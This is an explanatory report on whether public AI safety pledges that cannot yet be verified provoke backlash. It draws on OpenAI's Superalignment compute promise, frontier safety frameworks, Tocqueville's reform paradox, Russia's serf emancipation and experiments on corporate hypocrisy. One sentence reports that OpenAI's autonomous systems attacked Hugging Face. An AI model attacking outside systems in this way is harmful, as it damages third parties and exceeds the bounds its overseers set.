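# Do public safety pledges provoke backlash when compliance cannot yet be verified?

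## What an unverified pledge is and what counts as backlash

An unverified pledge is a public commitment that outsiders, and sometimes the pledger, cannot yet check. OpenAI made one in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Nobody outside the company could see how it allocated its computing power. Ten months later, OpenAI broke up the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

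The question is whether making a safety pledge leaves a company or minister worse off than staying silent. Promising a reform raises hopes, and if delivery disappoints, or nobody can show that it has happened, people may turn on whoever made the promise. If this usually happens, a well-meaning leader should keep quiet until there is something to show. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the conduct of AI companies, argues instead that a company which identifies a good action should announce it as well as take it, because the announcement makes the company more likely to follow through and may lead its competitors to do the same. In the same post, it asks companies to demonstrate that they are doing what they announced, and an unverified pledge lacks that demonstration.

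### Frontier safety frameworks and if-then commitments

AI developers put their most detailed safety promises into documents called frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). Each framework states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments, in which the developer promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, it will have specified safeguards in place or delay its work until it does.

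The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would release it only in settings where a determined user reliably failed to get that help. It would store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run a copy. A developer that could not meet those conditions would neither release the model nor keep it. Much of the format's appeal is that people who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does.

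Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and twelve had done so by December 2025. The promises vary widely in strength. According to a comparison in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI and Meta promise to stop developing a model that reaches their "critical" tier, in OpenAI's case until its safeguards meet a set standard. At its top tier, Nvidia requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee.

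Developers can also rewrite their frameworks before their pledges are tested, because the conditions that trigger those pledges may be years away. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had nine versions of its policy since September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and one of those revisions removed a promise to pause.

California has given the frameworks some legal force. Its 2025 statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and justify any material change within 30 days. It also bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. The statute penalises developers for misleading the public, but it leaves each developer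 to describe how it will use outside assessors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits of compliance.

### Why a pledge may be impossible to check

Verification means evidence of compliance that someone other than the pledger can inspect and test. Pledges lack such evidence for different reasons, and addressing one does little to address another.

Sometimes the pledger knows that it is complying but outsiders cannot verify it. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of its next model from November to January and would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on later ones (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's managers know when training starts, but the public has to take their word for it. Such secrecy can be legitimate. Wang,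 Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a company may keep a commitment without publishing proof, for instance because it does not want to describe how it protects its model weights. An auditor with enough access could settle such cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information" and notes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products.

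In other cases the pledger has not worked out what would count as compliance. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the Superalignment team how to calculate its 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, giving the team very little compute in the first year would not have broken the pledge. An auditor with full access to OpenAI's records could have found how much compute the team received, but would have had no standard for judging whether that amount complied.

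If-then commitments have the same problem at the trigger, because developers may be unable to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. The ideal test for the weapons example would give novices a model and basic equipment, and see whether they produced and released a weapon more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about chemistry and biology. The Carnegie Endowment's primer lists the ways these can mislead. A model may fail a test that it could pass with different prompts or extra tools, or pass because it has memorised similar tasks. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

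Some pledges concern outcomes that other people control. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes Anthropic's appeal in June 2026 for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier model development. Anthropic can slow its own work but cannot deliver such an agreement alone. An analysis from Fudan University notes that the plan needs well-resourced laboratories in different countries to act under the same conditions, so both the United States and China would have to take part. Similarly, a manufacturer that promises a cleaner supply chain depends on its suppliers, and a minister who promises a law may need other parties' votes to pass it.

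One solution is for a company to promise only what it controls. AI Lab Watch suggests that where a step is burdensome and would be useless if only one company took it, the company should commit to taking it once it has assurance that every other leading developer will, and should explain what assurance would be enough. A company can also add an escape clause, which states a condition under which it may stop keeping the pledge, such as a rival moving ahead without safeguards. Both approaches make the pledge easier to keep honestly, but outsiders must then also check whether the condition has been met.

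### From promise to backlash

The suspected mechanism has five steps: the pledge raises expectations, the pledger falls short or people doubt that it has delivered, somebody notices, people blame the pledger, and a group acts on that blame.

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 came close to that. In September, after news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In November the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints from AI safety researchers. One, Sydney Von Arx, said the assessors had very narrow access, only two seemed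 free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

An expectation gap is the difference between what an audience thought a pledge promised and what it sees delivered. Altman's phrase made this gap easy to measure, because people know roughly what an employee can see. Without the phrase, audiences might have seen the same programme as progress. Still, criticism in the press is not yet the last step in the chain.

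Any of the steps between a pledge and backlash may fail to happen. People may never hear of the pledge, or may discount it at once. When six AI companies signed a safety pact at the White House in September 2026, President Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody announced any means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). People who expected nothing from the pact would have no reason to be disappointed. Audiences may also make the opposite error and hear a firm promise in what the speaker meant as aspirational talk, a public statement of ideals that an organisation does not yet live up to. The pledger may keep the pledge, or may break it without the public finding out. Kahn's sources on the missing chips would speak only anonymously, some for fear of losing equity, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to claw back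 the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never used that clause and was changing the paperwork.

People can also blame a rival or a government instead of the pledger. When they do blame the pledger, the blame may take the form of perceived hypocrisy, the belief that a person or organisation claims to be something it is not. People who think a company is hypocritical may still keep buying from it.

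An experiment in which people resent a broken promise tests one or two of the five links, so it cannot show how often pledges end in boycotts or resignations. If each link held 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Real links are not independent, since a famous pledge attracts both high hopes and inquisitive reporters, and the true figure could be well above or below 17%.

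### What counts as backlash

Scholars define backlash differently. In *Climate policy backlash*, Patterson, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on climate policy and found that the concept is used in fragmented and inconsistent ways. The political scientists Karen Alter and Michael Zürn offer one of the stricter definitions, which requires a goal of returning to an earlier social condition, extraordinary aims and tactics, and entry into mainstream public debate. In *Backlash to Climate Policy*, Patterson (2023) described backlash as an abrupt and forceful reaction by a significant number of actors who want to reverse a policy. Eric Patashnik's definition, quoted on the podcast Trending Globally, requires only a sharp adverse reaction, with widely noticed resistance from organised groups, voters or the general public.

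The stricter definitions of backlash, which require a wish to restore the past or reverse a reform, fit pledges badly, because a customer who leaves a company over a broken safety promise wants the promised reform. For pledges, it makes more sense to define backlash as a hostile and damaging reaction by an identifiable group, such as customers, staff, investors, voters, regulators or campaigners. Examples include customers cancelling, staff resigning and regulators opening inquiries. Criticism on social media counts only if something of that kind follows. By this standard, OpenAI suffered some backlash in May 2024, when Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". It is harder to say whether he left because of the broken promise or would have left over the shortage of compute anyway.

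Critics' motives also need separating, because a pledge may be responsible for only some of the hostility. Anger at a breach comes from people who wanted the reform and believed the promise. Others distrust the pledge itself, even before any breach. When the companies signed the September pact, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce AI's harms. Opponents of the reform would attack a kept promise harder than a broken one. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would have calmed the critics. Keeping the promise would satisfy those angry at a breach, and good evidence might win over some of the distrustful, but opponents would still want the promise withdrawn.

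Campaigns can mix these groups together. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic", which accused Anthropic of retreating from its safety commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* noted that both advocates of slower AI development and supporters of faster progress had backed it. Supporters of faster progress are unlikely to be upset about losing a promise to pause, though they may sincerely dislike hypocrisy. Counting every signature as anger at a breach would therefore overstate that anger. Backlash over climate policy also has mixed motives. In Utrecht University's *From pushback to progress*, the researcher Ksenia Anisimova describes backlash against strict climate measures as uncommon but sometimes disproportionate in its effects. It can come from people who find a policy too ambitious or, as with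 Germany's coal phase-out, not ambitious enough.

### The right comparison

Testing whether a pledge backfired requires comparing the reaction to it with the reaction to the same conduct without a pledge. Most commentary instead compares a broken pledge with a kept one, which measures the effect of breaking a pledge. A hypothetical survey that asks people to rate a company out of 100 illustrates the difference.

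| | Reform delivered | Reform not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| **Company made a pledge** | 70 | 45 |
| **Company said nothing** | 60 | 40 |

In the top row, the company that breaks its pledge scores 25 points less than the company that keeps it. Because the two companies behaved differently, the gap mostly reflects a preference for companies that deliver, and it doesn't show that pledging is reckless. The right-hand column is a better test of the pledge itself, because both companies failed to deliver and only one had promised to. That company scores 45, and the one that made no pledge scores 40. In this example the broken pledge raised the score slightly, perhaps because people gave some credit for the intention.

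If the figure for silence were 55 instead of 40, the gap between a kept and a broken pledge would still be 25 points, but the broken pledge would be 10 points worse than silence. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost when it falls on a leader who commits publicly and then backs down.

With the altered figure, whether the company should pledge depends on how likely it is to deliver. The pledge gains 10 points if the reform happens (70 rather than 60) and loses 10 if it does not, so it is worth making only when the chance of delivery is better than even. In general, if keeping a pledge gains *g* points over delivering without one, and breaking it loses *l* points compared with failing without one, the break-even chance of delivery is *l* / (*g* + *l*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the company should be at least 75% sure of delivering before it pledges. A company that cannot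 yet measure its own compliance, or whose compliance depends on its rivals, is poorly placed to judge whether its chance is that high.

Outside experiments, there is usually no measure of how people would have reacted to a silent failure, meaning the same conduct without a pledge. If OpenAI had never mentioned 20%, the Superalignment team might have had just as few chips and Leike might still have resigned, but Kahn would have had no published number to compare with what the team received. Without the pledge, the team might also have received even less. Promises sometimes change what the promiser does, and a comparison that holds conduct fixed leaves out that benefit.

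## How a promised reform can raise expectations faster than it delivers

A pledge can advance a reform and still leave people angrier if it raises their expectations more than it improves what they get. Political scientists usually trace this idea to the French politician and historian Alexis de Tocqueville, who argued in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789* (1856, also translated as *The Old Regime and the Revolution*) that a bad government is usually in most danger when it starts to reform. He thought people put up with a hardship while it seems inevitable but find it unbearable once they can hope to escape it. Each abuse that a government removes also makes the remaining ones more noticeable.

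His evidence came from the last decades of the French monarchy. By his account, the country grew rich unusually fast in the twenty years before 1789, and officials applied harsh tax laws more gently. Around Paris, where reform had gone furthest, peasants no longer owed forced labour, and officials assessed the taille, a direct tax, in open meetings. That region became a centre of the Revolution. People fought the Revolution longest near the mouth of the Loire and in Poitou and Brittany, where old institutions had changed least. The contrast is suggestive at best, because these regions differed in many other ways, including their distance from the capital.

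Tocqueville was also writing mostly about relief that people had already received rather than relief they had been promised. He came closer to pledges when he discussed the public debt. Earlier kings had also failed to pay their creditors, but by 1789 far more families had lent money to the state or worked on its contracts, so the same broken commitments angered many more people. The larger number of people with something to lose explains part of that anger, even without a rise in expectations.

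*Economic Development, Mobility, and Political Discontent* (Healy, Kosec and Mo, 2017) tested Tocqueville's idea on individuals through a face-to-face survey in Pakistan. The survey subtly changed how respondents saw their own economic position, how much social mobility they saw around them, or both. Political discontent often rose most when people felt their own position slipping in a society where others could move up. This suggests that hope makes disappointment worse, although the experiment did not involve a promise.

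### A model of reform and revolt

Tocqueville's account does not explain why a reforming government cannot satisfy the hopes it raises. In *The Tocqueville Paradox*, the political scientists Finkel and Gehlbach (2018) argue that the government often has to rely on others to carry out the reform, who may lose from it.

Their model has two players, a local elite and the citizens who live under it, who both want a resource such as land. A central government has promised the citizens a certain share. Finkel and Gehlbach take that promise as given and work out what follows:

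1. The government transfers the promised share of whatever part of the resource it controls. This part of the reform always goes through in full.
2. The elite controls the rest of the resource and decides how much of the promised share to hand over.
3. The citizens see what they have received and decide whether to revolt. If they do, the elite loses a fixed amount.

Citizens also lose something by revolting, and the elite must decide how much land to hand over before it knows how large that loss would be. Handing over more land makes revolt less likely, but the elite cannot be sure it will prevent one. Because each acre given up is a certain loss and revolt is only a possibility, the elite stops short of the full reform.

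In the basic version of the model, citizens revolt because they are aggrieved and expect no material gain from it. They judge the reform against two reference points, the old situation and the promised one. An improvement on the old situation reduces their grievance, and a shortfall from the promise increases it. Finkel and Gehlbach borrow this from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point. Their formula for the grievance simplifies to:

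grievance = λ(*p* − *d*) − β(*p* − *s*)

Here *s* is what citizens had before, *p* is what the government promised, and *d* is what the elite delivers. The elite controls a share λ (lambda) of the resource. Citizens give a weight of β (beta) to improvements on the old situation and 1 − β to shortfalls.

Suppose the government promises one more unit and the elite does not respond. The shortfall grows on the part the elite controls, which adds λ(1 − β) to the grievance. Citizens receive the extra unit on the part the government controls, which subtracts β(1 − λ). The net change is λ − β, so a bigger promise makes people angrier when λ is larger than β, meaning that the elite controls much of the delivery and citizens give little credit for partial progress.

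In that case, the elite hands over more land to head off a revolt, but never enough to offset the extra grievance. Its total loss in a revolt is the same however much it has agreed to concede, so the more it concedes, the less it still has to lose and the less it will give up to prevent a revolt. A more ambitious reform therefore leads to larger concessions but also makes revolt more likely. When λ is smaller than β, a more ambitious reform makes revolt less likely, and the elite responds by handing over less of its own part.

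Finkel and Gehlbach find an effect in the same direction when they assume that citizens can also revolt for material gain, and when they assume that revolt in one place encourages revolt in another. But the effect weakens as material motives become more important relative to grievance.

The model also assumes, more questionably, that citizens measure delivery against the whole promise, however unlikely the elite was to keep it. Citizens who had expected the elite to dilute the reform might feel less cheated when it did. The model therefore fits people who already consider the promised share theirs. It applies less well to audiences who discount a promise from the start, as some critics did with the safety pact that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

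### A worked example

A simplified case shows how a bigger promise can deliver more and anger more. Suppose a landlord controls all the land, so λ is 1, and citizens weigh a shortfall twice as heavily as a gain, so β is one third. Multiplying the formula by three to remove the fractions gives:

change in grievance = 2(*p* − *d*) − (*d* − *s*)

The citizens start with nothing (*s* = 0). The table compares a modest reform, an ambitious one and no reform at all.

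| Promised | Delivered | Shortfall, counted double | Gain over the old level | Change in grievance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 | +2 |

Under the ambitious reform, the citizens end up with 6 units of land instead of 5, but they are angrier. Raising the promise by 3 units led the landlord to hand over only 1 more, when he would have had to hand over 2 more to keep the grievance from growing. This is consistent with the full model, in which the landlord concedes exactly one extra unit for every three promised if all possible costs of revolt are equally likely.

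The promise of 7 leaves people calmer than no reform would, and the promise of 10 leaves them angrier. The turning point is a promise of 8, where the landlord would deliver 5⅓ and the grievance would be back at zero. A reformer who wanted only to avoid trouble would promise less than 8, while one who cared more about how much land changed hands might still promise 10 and accept the risk.

In the model, the landlord gives up nothing unless there is a reform, so they would not have handed over the 6 units without a pledge. If they had, the grievance would have fallen by 6, which makes the promise of 10 look disastrous by comparison.

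### Russia's emancipation of the serfs

In *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015), Finkel, Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen had already studied a case that fits the model, the emancipation of Russia's serfs, who were peasants legally bound to nobles' land. Because the study came before the model, the case cannot count as a successful prediction. It is still a hard case for Tocqueville's critics, since Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs largely to prevent unrest. In 1856 he warned Moscow's nobles that if the state did not abolish serfdom, the serfs might do it themselves.

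Alexander announced in December 1858 that serfdom would end, but he signed the terms only in February 1861 and made them public the following month. Serfs gained personal freedom at once. Many had also expected free land, but they had to buy it, repaying the state over 49 years, or keep paying or working for the landowner to use it. The details varied from estate to estate. The government left landowners to draft the charters that set how much land the peasants would have and what they owed for it.

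The government had little choice, because it had no national land register and, by Finkel and Gehlbach's count, fewer than five thousand political and security police for the whole empire. Many landowners used the charters to cut the peasants' plots and keep the best soil. The government appointed "peace arbitrators" to check the charters, but it recruited them from the local nobility. One of them, the novelist Leo Tolstoy, wrote that neighbouring landowners wanted to beat him up and put him on trial. More than a quarter of the arbitrators quit between 1861 and 1863. At the start of 1863, there were 73,195 charters in force, about half of them without the peasants' signatures.

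To measure unrest, Finkel and colleagues used a chronicle of peasant disturbances that Soviet historians had compiled, mostly from state archives. They read and classified every entry from 1851 to 1871, which left them with 3,615 events in 45 provinces. Most of their analysis concerns peasants' refusals to work, pay or accept the terms of liberation, and cases of theft and violence.

The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change over the same years in a group that the reform did not directly affect. The comparison group was peasants living on land that belonged to the state or the royal family, who made up slightly less than half of Russia's peasants. They already had more freedom than serfs, and the 1861 reform did not apply to them. A simple count of events before and after 1861 could mislead, because a bad harvest or a change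 in record-keeping might also raise the numbers, but anything that affected both groups equally cancels out in the comparison.

Refusals among serfs rose by 720% in 1861 and 1862, compared with the decade before. In an average province, serfs were involved in about eight more refusals a year and about two more cases of theft and violence. Refusals among the other peasants fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. The army used more than 80 regiments to restore order. From 1863, refusals by former serfs fell to about a fifth below their level before the reform, although disturbances tended to be larger.

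The rise persisted in several checks. It appeared in records from the archive that held mainly political police reports, and among disturbances that spread beyond a single village. When the researchers compared 1861 and 1862 with only the three years before them, the estimated rise was about 20% smaller.

That last check is especially relevant to unverified pledges because two of its three comparison years, 1859 and 1860, fell after the tsar's announcement but before anyone knew the terms of the reform. Refusals were still about 3.7 times as frequent in 1861 and 1862 as in 1858 to 1860. Unrest rose somewhat in the late 1850s, which the researchers connect with the aftermath of the Crimean War, but the great wave came once people could see what the reform offered.

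The chronicle records an immediate cause for about 57% of events. Liberation was the issue in 387 disturbances among serfs in 1861 and 1862, and 350 of these were over its terms. Some peasants refused to believe that the terms were genuine. Rumours spread that the tsar would issue a second, "real" manifesto after two years, and hopes of a second liberation were linked to 30 disturbances in 1861 and 1862 and another 33 in 1863. Disturbances over liberation were also more common where fertile soil gave peasants and landowners more to fight over.

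### What the Russian evidence cannot separate

Peasants who complained about the terms of liberation could have been objecting to the tsar's manifesto or to the landowner's charter. In the model, the charter causes the anger, because local agents deliver less than the centre promised. But some of the Russian anger came too early for the charters to explain it. In spring 1861, when landowners still had most of a year to draw up their charters, about 9,000 peasants in Saratov province refused to cultivate their landlords' fields and began preparing an armed uprising. There were also slightly more disturbances in 1861 than in 1862. Disappointment with what the landowners did probably explains a good part of the unrest, but disappointment with the manifesto itself must explain some of it.

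Finkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their data do not show expectations directly. Peasants may have protested because they felt cheated, because they thought the tsar would back them against the landowners, or because charters were still under negotiation and refusing to work was a way to bargain. Bargaining would help explain why unrest fell from 1863, when there was less left to negotiate, but the troops would also help explain it.

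The choice of comparison group matters more for deciding whether to make a pledge at all. That group, state peasants, received neither the promise nor the reform, so the 720% increase combines the effects of the announcement, the disappointing terms and the landowners' conduct. Isolating the promise's effect would require serfs who received the same land on the same terms without a prior proclamation, and there were none.

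Historians have also criticized the underlying records. *The Peasant Movement in Russia on the Eve of Emancipation*, a Russian-language article, argues that Soviet scholars never agreed on what to count as one protest, and used villages, counties, provinces or numbers of participants as they saw fit. Finkel and colleagues reduced this problem by classifying each entry themselves, but they could not recover events that the chroniclers left out. The chroniclers wanted to document the struggle of all peasants against exploitation, so they had reason to exaggerate unrest but no obvious reason to exaggerate it only among serfs. Flawed counting could easily make the 720% figure wrong, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the recorded surge occurred only among serfs.

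### When reform calms unrest

Tocqueville thought that only a political genius could save a ruler who set out to relieve an oppressed people. Finkel and Gehlbach are less pessimistic. In their model, a government that can carry out most of a reform itself should promise as much as possible, because a bigger reform then delivers more and reduces revolt. The same is true if local agents do the work but the government can detect and punish those who hold back, since a large enough penalty makes them deliver in full and leaves citizens no shortfall to resent. Ambitious promises become dangerous when the government must rely on people who lose from the reform and cannot make them deliver it. Governments that cannot carry out a reform themselves also tend to be unable to enforce it, as in Russia, where the government had to recruit inspectors from the class they were meant to inspect.

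In their 2020 book *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*, Finkel and Gehlbach compare reforms that calmed people with reforms that provoked them. In ancient Rome, the land law of Tiberius Gracchus seems to have caused no revolt among the Roman citizens it was meant to help, and officials could draw on earlier experience of redistributing land. But it may have contributed to a war with Rome's Italian allies. In Bolivia, a central commission dominated by supporters of reform directed land redistribution, and the peasants who gained from it did not rebel. In Peru, land reform encouraged unrest under President Fernando Belaúnde Terry, but peasants who gained land under the later military ruler Juan Velasco Alvarado stayed quiet.

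These are short narrative histories, and the authors knew how each one ended when they judged who had controlled delivery. Statistical work on Latin America gives their argument some independent support. In *Land Reform and Civil Conflict*, Albertus (2020) studied land expropriations in Peru from 1969 to 1980 and rural killings during the internal conflict of the following two decades. The military government organised the reform by zones whose borders often cut across administrative boundaries, so he could compare districts near those borders that had experienced more and less reform. He found that greater land reform led to less conflict later.

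The results in Colombia were more mixed. *Land Reform as a Counterinsurgency Policy* (Albertus and Kaplan, 2013) examined guerrilla activity there from 1988 to 2000. Powerful landholders had blocked most large-scale reform, so the reform that did happen was mostly limited and scattered. Large-scale reform reduced insurgency in areas under guerrilla threat, while incomplete reform increased conflict elsewhere. Both studies measured how much land changed hands, not what governments had promised. They support the claim that thorough reform reduces conflict more than partial reform does, but they don't test whether a bigger promise makes partial delivery more dangerous.

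### Companies that depend on others to deliver

Finkel and Gehlbach wrote about governments and peasants, so applying their conditions to companies is an inference. Experiments on how people judge companies test that inference more directly than evidence from peasant revolts does.

The audiences differ in ways that should make corporate backlash milder. Many serfs heard the tsar's manifesto read out in church, and they stood to lose the land they lived on. Rules that tied them to their village commune made it very hard to leave. Most customers have much less at stake in a company's pledge, may never have heard of it and can switch to a competitor. Employees who took a job because of a pledge have more at stake than customers do.

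Suppliers are the closest equivalent to the landowners in the model. A manufacturer that promises to clean up its supply chain needs its suppliers to pay for changes they may not want. It can write the new standard into its contracts, inspect factories and drop suppliers that fail. If those measures work, a more ambitious pledge should add little risk. If the manufacturer does not know who supplies its suppliers, its position is similar to the tsar's without a land register.

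Russian peasants turned on the landowners and often went on trusting the tsar, who had made the promise. By contrast, a company that makes a pledge will probably take most of the criticism itself, because customers are more likely to know the brand than the factory. That also gives suppliers less reason to deliver. In the model, the elite makes concessions because a revolt would hurt it, but a supplier nobody has heard of has little to fear unless the company passes the damage on.

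Staff can dilute a reform too. Finkel and Gehlbach give the example of education reforms, which depend on what teachers do. A company's product teams might likewise skimp on safety tests that delay their releases. Senior managers usually have more control over their staff than a weak state has over its nobles. If they use that control, the company is closer to the case in which ambitious promises are safe.

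The model assumes, however, that a central authority fully carries out whatever it controls, so it can't account for one that breaks its own promise. It therefore fits poorly with OpenAI's pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team, because Kahn's sources blamed the company's own leadership. Since reluctant local agents don't explain a failure by the leadership, a change in the leaders' priorities might.

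A pledge that depends on rivals, such as a promise to pause work when pausing makes sense only if competitors do too, looks riskier than anything in the model. The company cannot inspect or punish its rivals, and they have promised nothing. If the public turns against the company for falling short, its rivals lose nothing and may even gain customers. A bolder promise would then raise expectations without getting rivals to do any more. In the worked example, delivery would stay at 5 when the promise rose from 7 to 10, and the change in grievance would be +5 instead of +2.

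## How people judge companies that break their pledges

Material loss can explain only a little of the anger most customers feel when a company breaks a pledge. Psychologists and marketing researchers have mostly studied another cause, the feeling of being misled.

### Hypocrisy as a false signal

People might dislike hypocrites for being inconsistent, for lacking the self-control to live up to their values, or for knowingly doing what they believe is wrong. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes another reason, called false signalling. Someone who condemns a wrong implies that they do not commit it, so a hypocrite gets credit for virtue they lack. On this theory, a gap between words and conduct matters because the words deceived people.

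In an online study, 619 people read about wrongs such as a runner taking performance-enhancing drugs and a student cheating on a take-home exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the wrong, but only if they had no information about how that character behaved, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In a second study, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than directly denying having done it. In a third, people thought less of someone who illegally downloaded music while condemning the practice than of someone who did it and lied about it.

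The most important experiment introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn a wrong but admit that they sometimes commit it. Readers judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. This suggests that people don't object to inconsistency itself, since an honest hypocrite's words and conduct conflict as much as an ordinary hypocrite's. But readers did not forgive characters who condemned one wrong they were committing and confessed to a different, equally serious one.

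A company's pledge differs from these condemnations because it is about the future. A company that announces a target in good faith and misses it two years later did not say anything false when it made the announcement. But audiences may take the announcement as evidence of what the company is already like, and that impression can be false from the start. The theory also suggests that a developer that calls its rivals reckless takes a bigger risk than one that only describes its own plans, although the experiments were about individuals rather than companies.

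Admitting a failing does not always help. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies, with 3,545 participants in total, of speakers who took a flexible stance on honesty, such as "It is sometimes okay to lie", and behaved accordingly. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Huppert concludes that admitting to moral nuance harms people even more than hypocrisy does. The honest hypocrites, by contrast, upheld the standard and admitted falling short of it. If that difference explains the conflicting results, a company is safer saying it has missed its target than saying the target does not always apply.

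### Speaking before or after the conduct

The marketing study *Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) examined what happens when reports of a company's conduct contradict its statements on corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning its social and environmental efforts. In one version, people learned of the company's stated standards before the conduct that broke them, and in the other they learned of the conduct first.

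People saw more hypocrisy when a company's responsibility statement came before the conduct that contradicted it. An earlier statement sets a standard that the conduct then violates, whereas the same statement made after a scandal can pass for a promise to improve. The contradiction increased perceived hypocrisy in either order, however, and the researchers concluded that responsibility statements can be counterproductive. People who thought the company hypocritical were less inclined to believe it was socially responsible, which worsened their attitude towards it.

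Cen April Yue and colleagues also found that order matters. In their two experiments, with 361 and 291 American adults, people reacted more negatively when a company did good and bad at the same time than when the good followed the bad, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *The Joint Effect of Corporate Social Irresponsibility and Social Responsibility*.

It is riskier for a company to make a pledge before anyone can see what it does than to make a statement afterward. Wagner and colleagues tested two ways to reduce that risk, one of which was to vary how abstract the company's policy statement was. The right wording reduced the risk of speaking first and could also make a later statement more effective. The first effect probably occurs because a vague statement, such as "we care about the people who make our products", gives a later news report less to contradict than a promise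 that no supplier will employ anyone under 16. However, a vague statement also gives outsiders less to check.

The other method was inoculation, which means exposing people to a mild form of a criticism before they hear the strong form. For example, a clothing company announcing its labour standards might say that it buys from hundreds of factories and that inspectors will probably find violations in some of them. Inoculation reduced perceived hypocrisy and limited the harm that followed from it, whether the company spoke before or after the conduct came to light. This fits the result for honest hypocrites, because a company that warns of its likely failures claims less virtue than one that promises a clean record.

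### Missing a goal and hiding a motive

Researchers often distinguish two kinds of corporate hypocrisy. A company may fall short of a goal it sincerely pursued, or its actions may suggest that it never meant what it said. Volkswagen is a standard example of the second kind, because it claimed a strong commitment to the environment while cheating on emissions tests. Many scholars expected people to judge the second kind more harshly than the first.

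Lewin and Warren tested this in the last of the six studies in *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* (2024), after measuring reactions to each kind separately. In most of the studies, people rated the company on a seven-point hypocrisy scale adapted from Wagner and colleagues, with statements such as "Caterpillar acts hypocritically" and "Caterpillar keeps its promises". The table gives one main result from each study.

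| Participants | Company | What they saw | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 students | Nova (invented) | Two scenarios: a good company report that the press contradicts, and a bad report that the press confirms | Average preference of 5.01 out of 7, where 7 favours the confirmed bad report |
| 300 Americans | Caterpillar | A page on sustainability, with or without an article on its lobbying against climate action | Hypocrisy 5.27 with the article, 3.03 without |
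| 185 Americans | Nova | A good or bad company report, with good, bad or no press coverage | Hypocrisy 4.34 if the sources conflicted, 3.81 if not |
| 107 adults, mostly British | Nova | A good company report, with or without press figures showing decline | About 8 percentage points less of their retirement savings invested |
| 156 British adults | Antrapod (invented) | Sustainability goals, with or without an article on lobbying | Interest in buying down 0.92 points out of 7 |
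| 450 adults, mostly British | Clorox or Monsanto | A good company report alone, or with news of poor results or of lobbying | Hypocrisy up about 1.3 points for Clorox and 0.5 to 0.6 for Monsanto |

The figures for savings and buying are estimates of how much of the effect was due to perceived hypocrisy. Using the same method, the researchers linked perceived hypocrisy to greater moral outrage and less interest in working for the company.

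Reading about Caterpillar's lobbying also made people more likely to write a message in response to a Caterpillar tweet. Participants could ignore the tweet, like it, share it or reply, and those who had read about the lobbying had 22 times the odds of writing a message. This does not mean that 22 times as many people wrote one, because odds exaggerate differences in probability when an action is common in one group and rare in the other. The equivalent figure for the 185 Americans who read about Nova is less reliable. The paper reports that conflicting information made accusations of hypocrisy 43 times more likely, but its printed coefficient corresponds to an odds ratio of only about 7.

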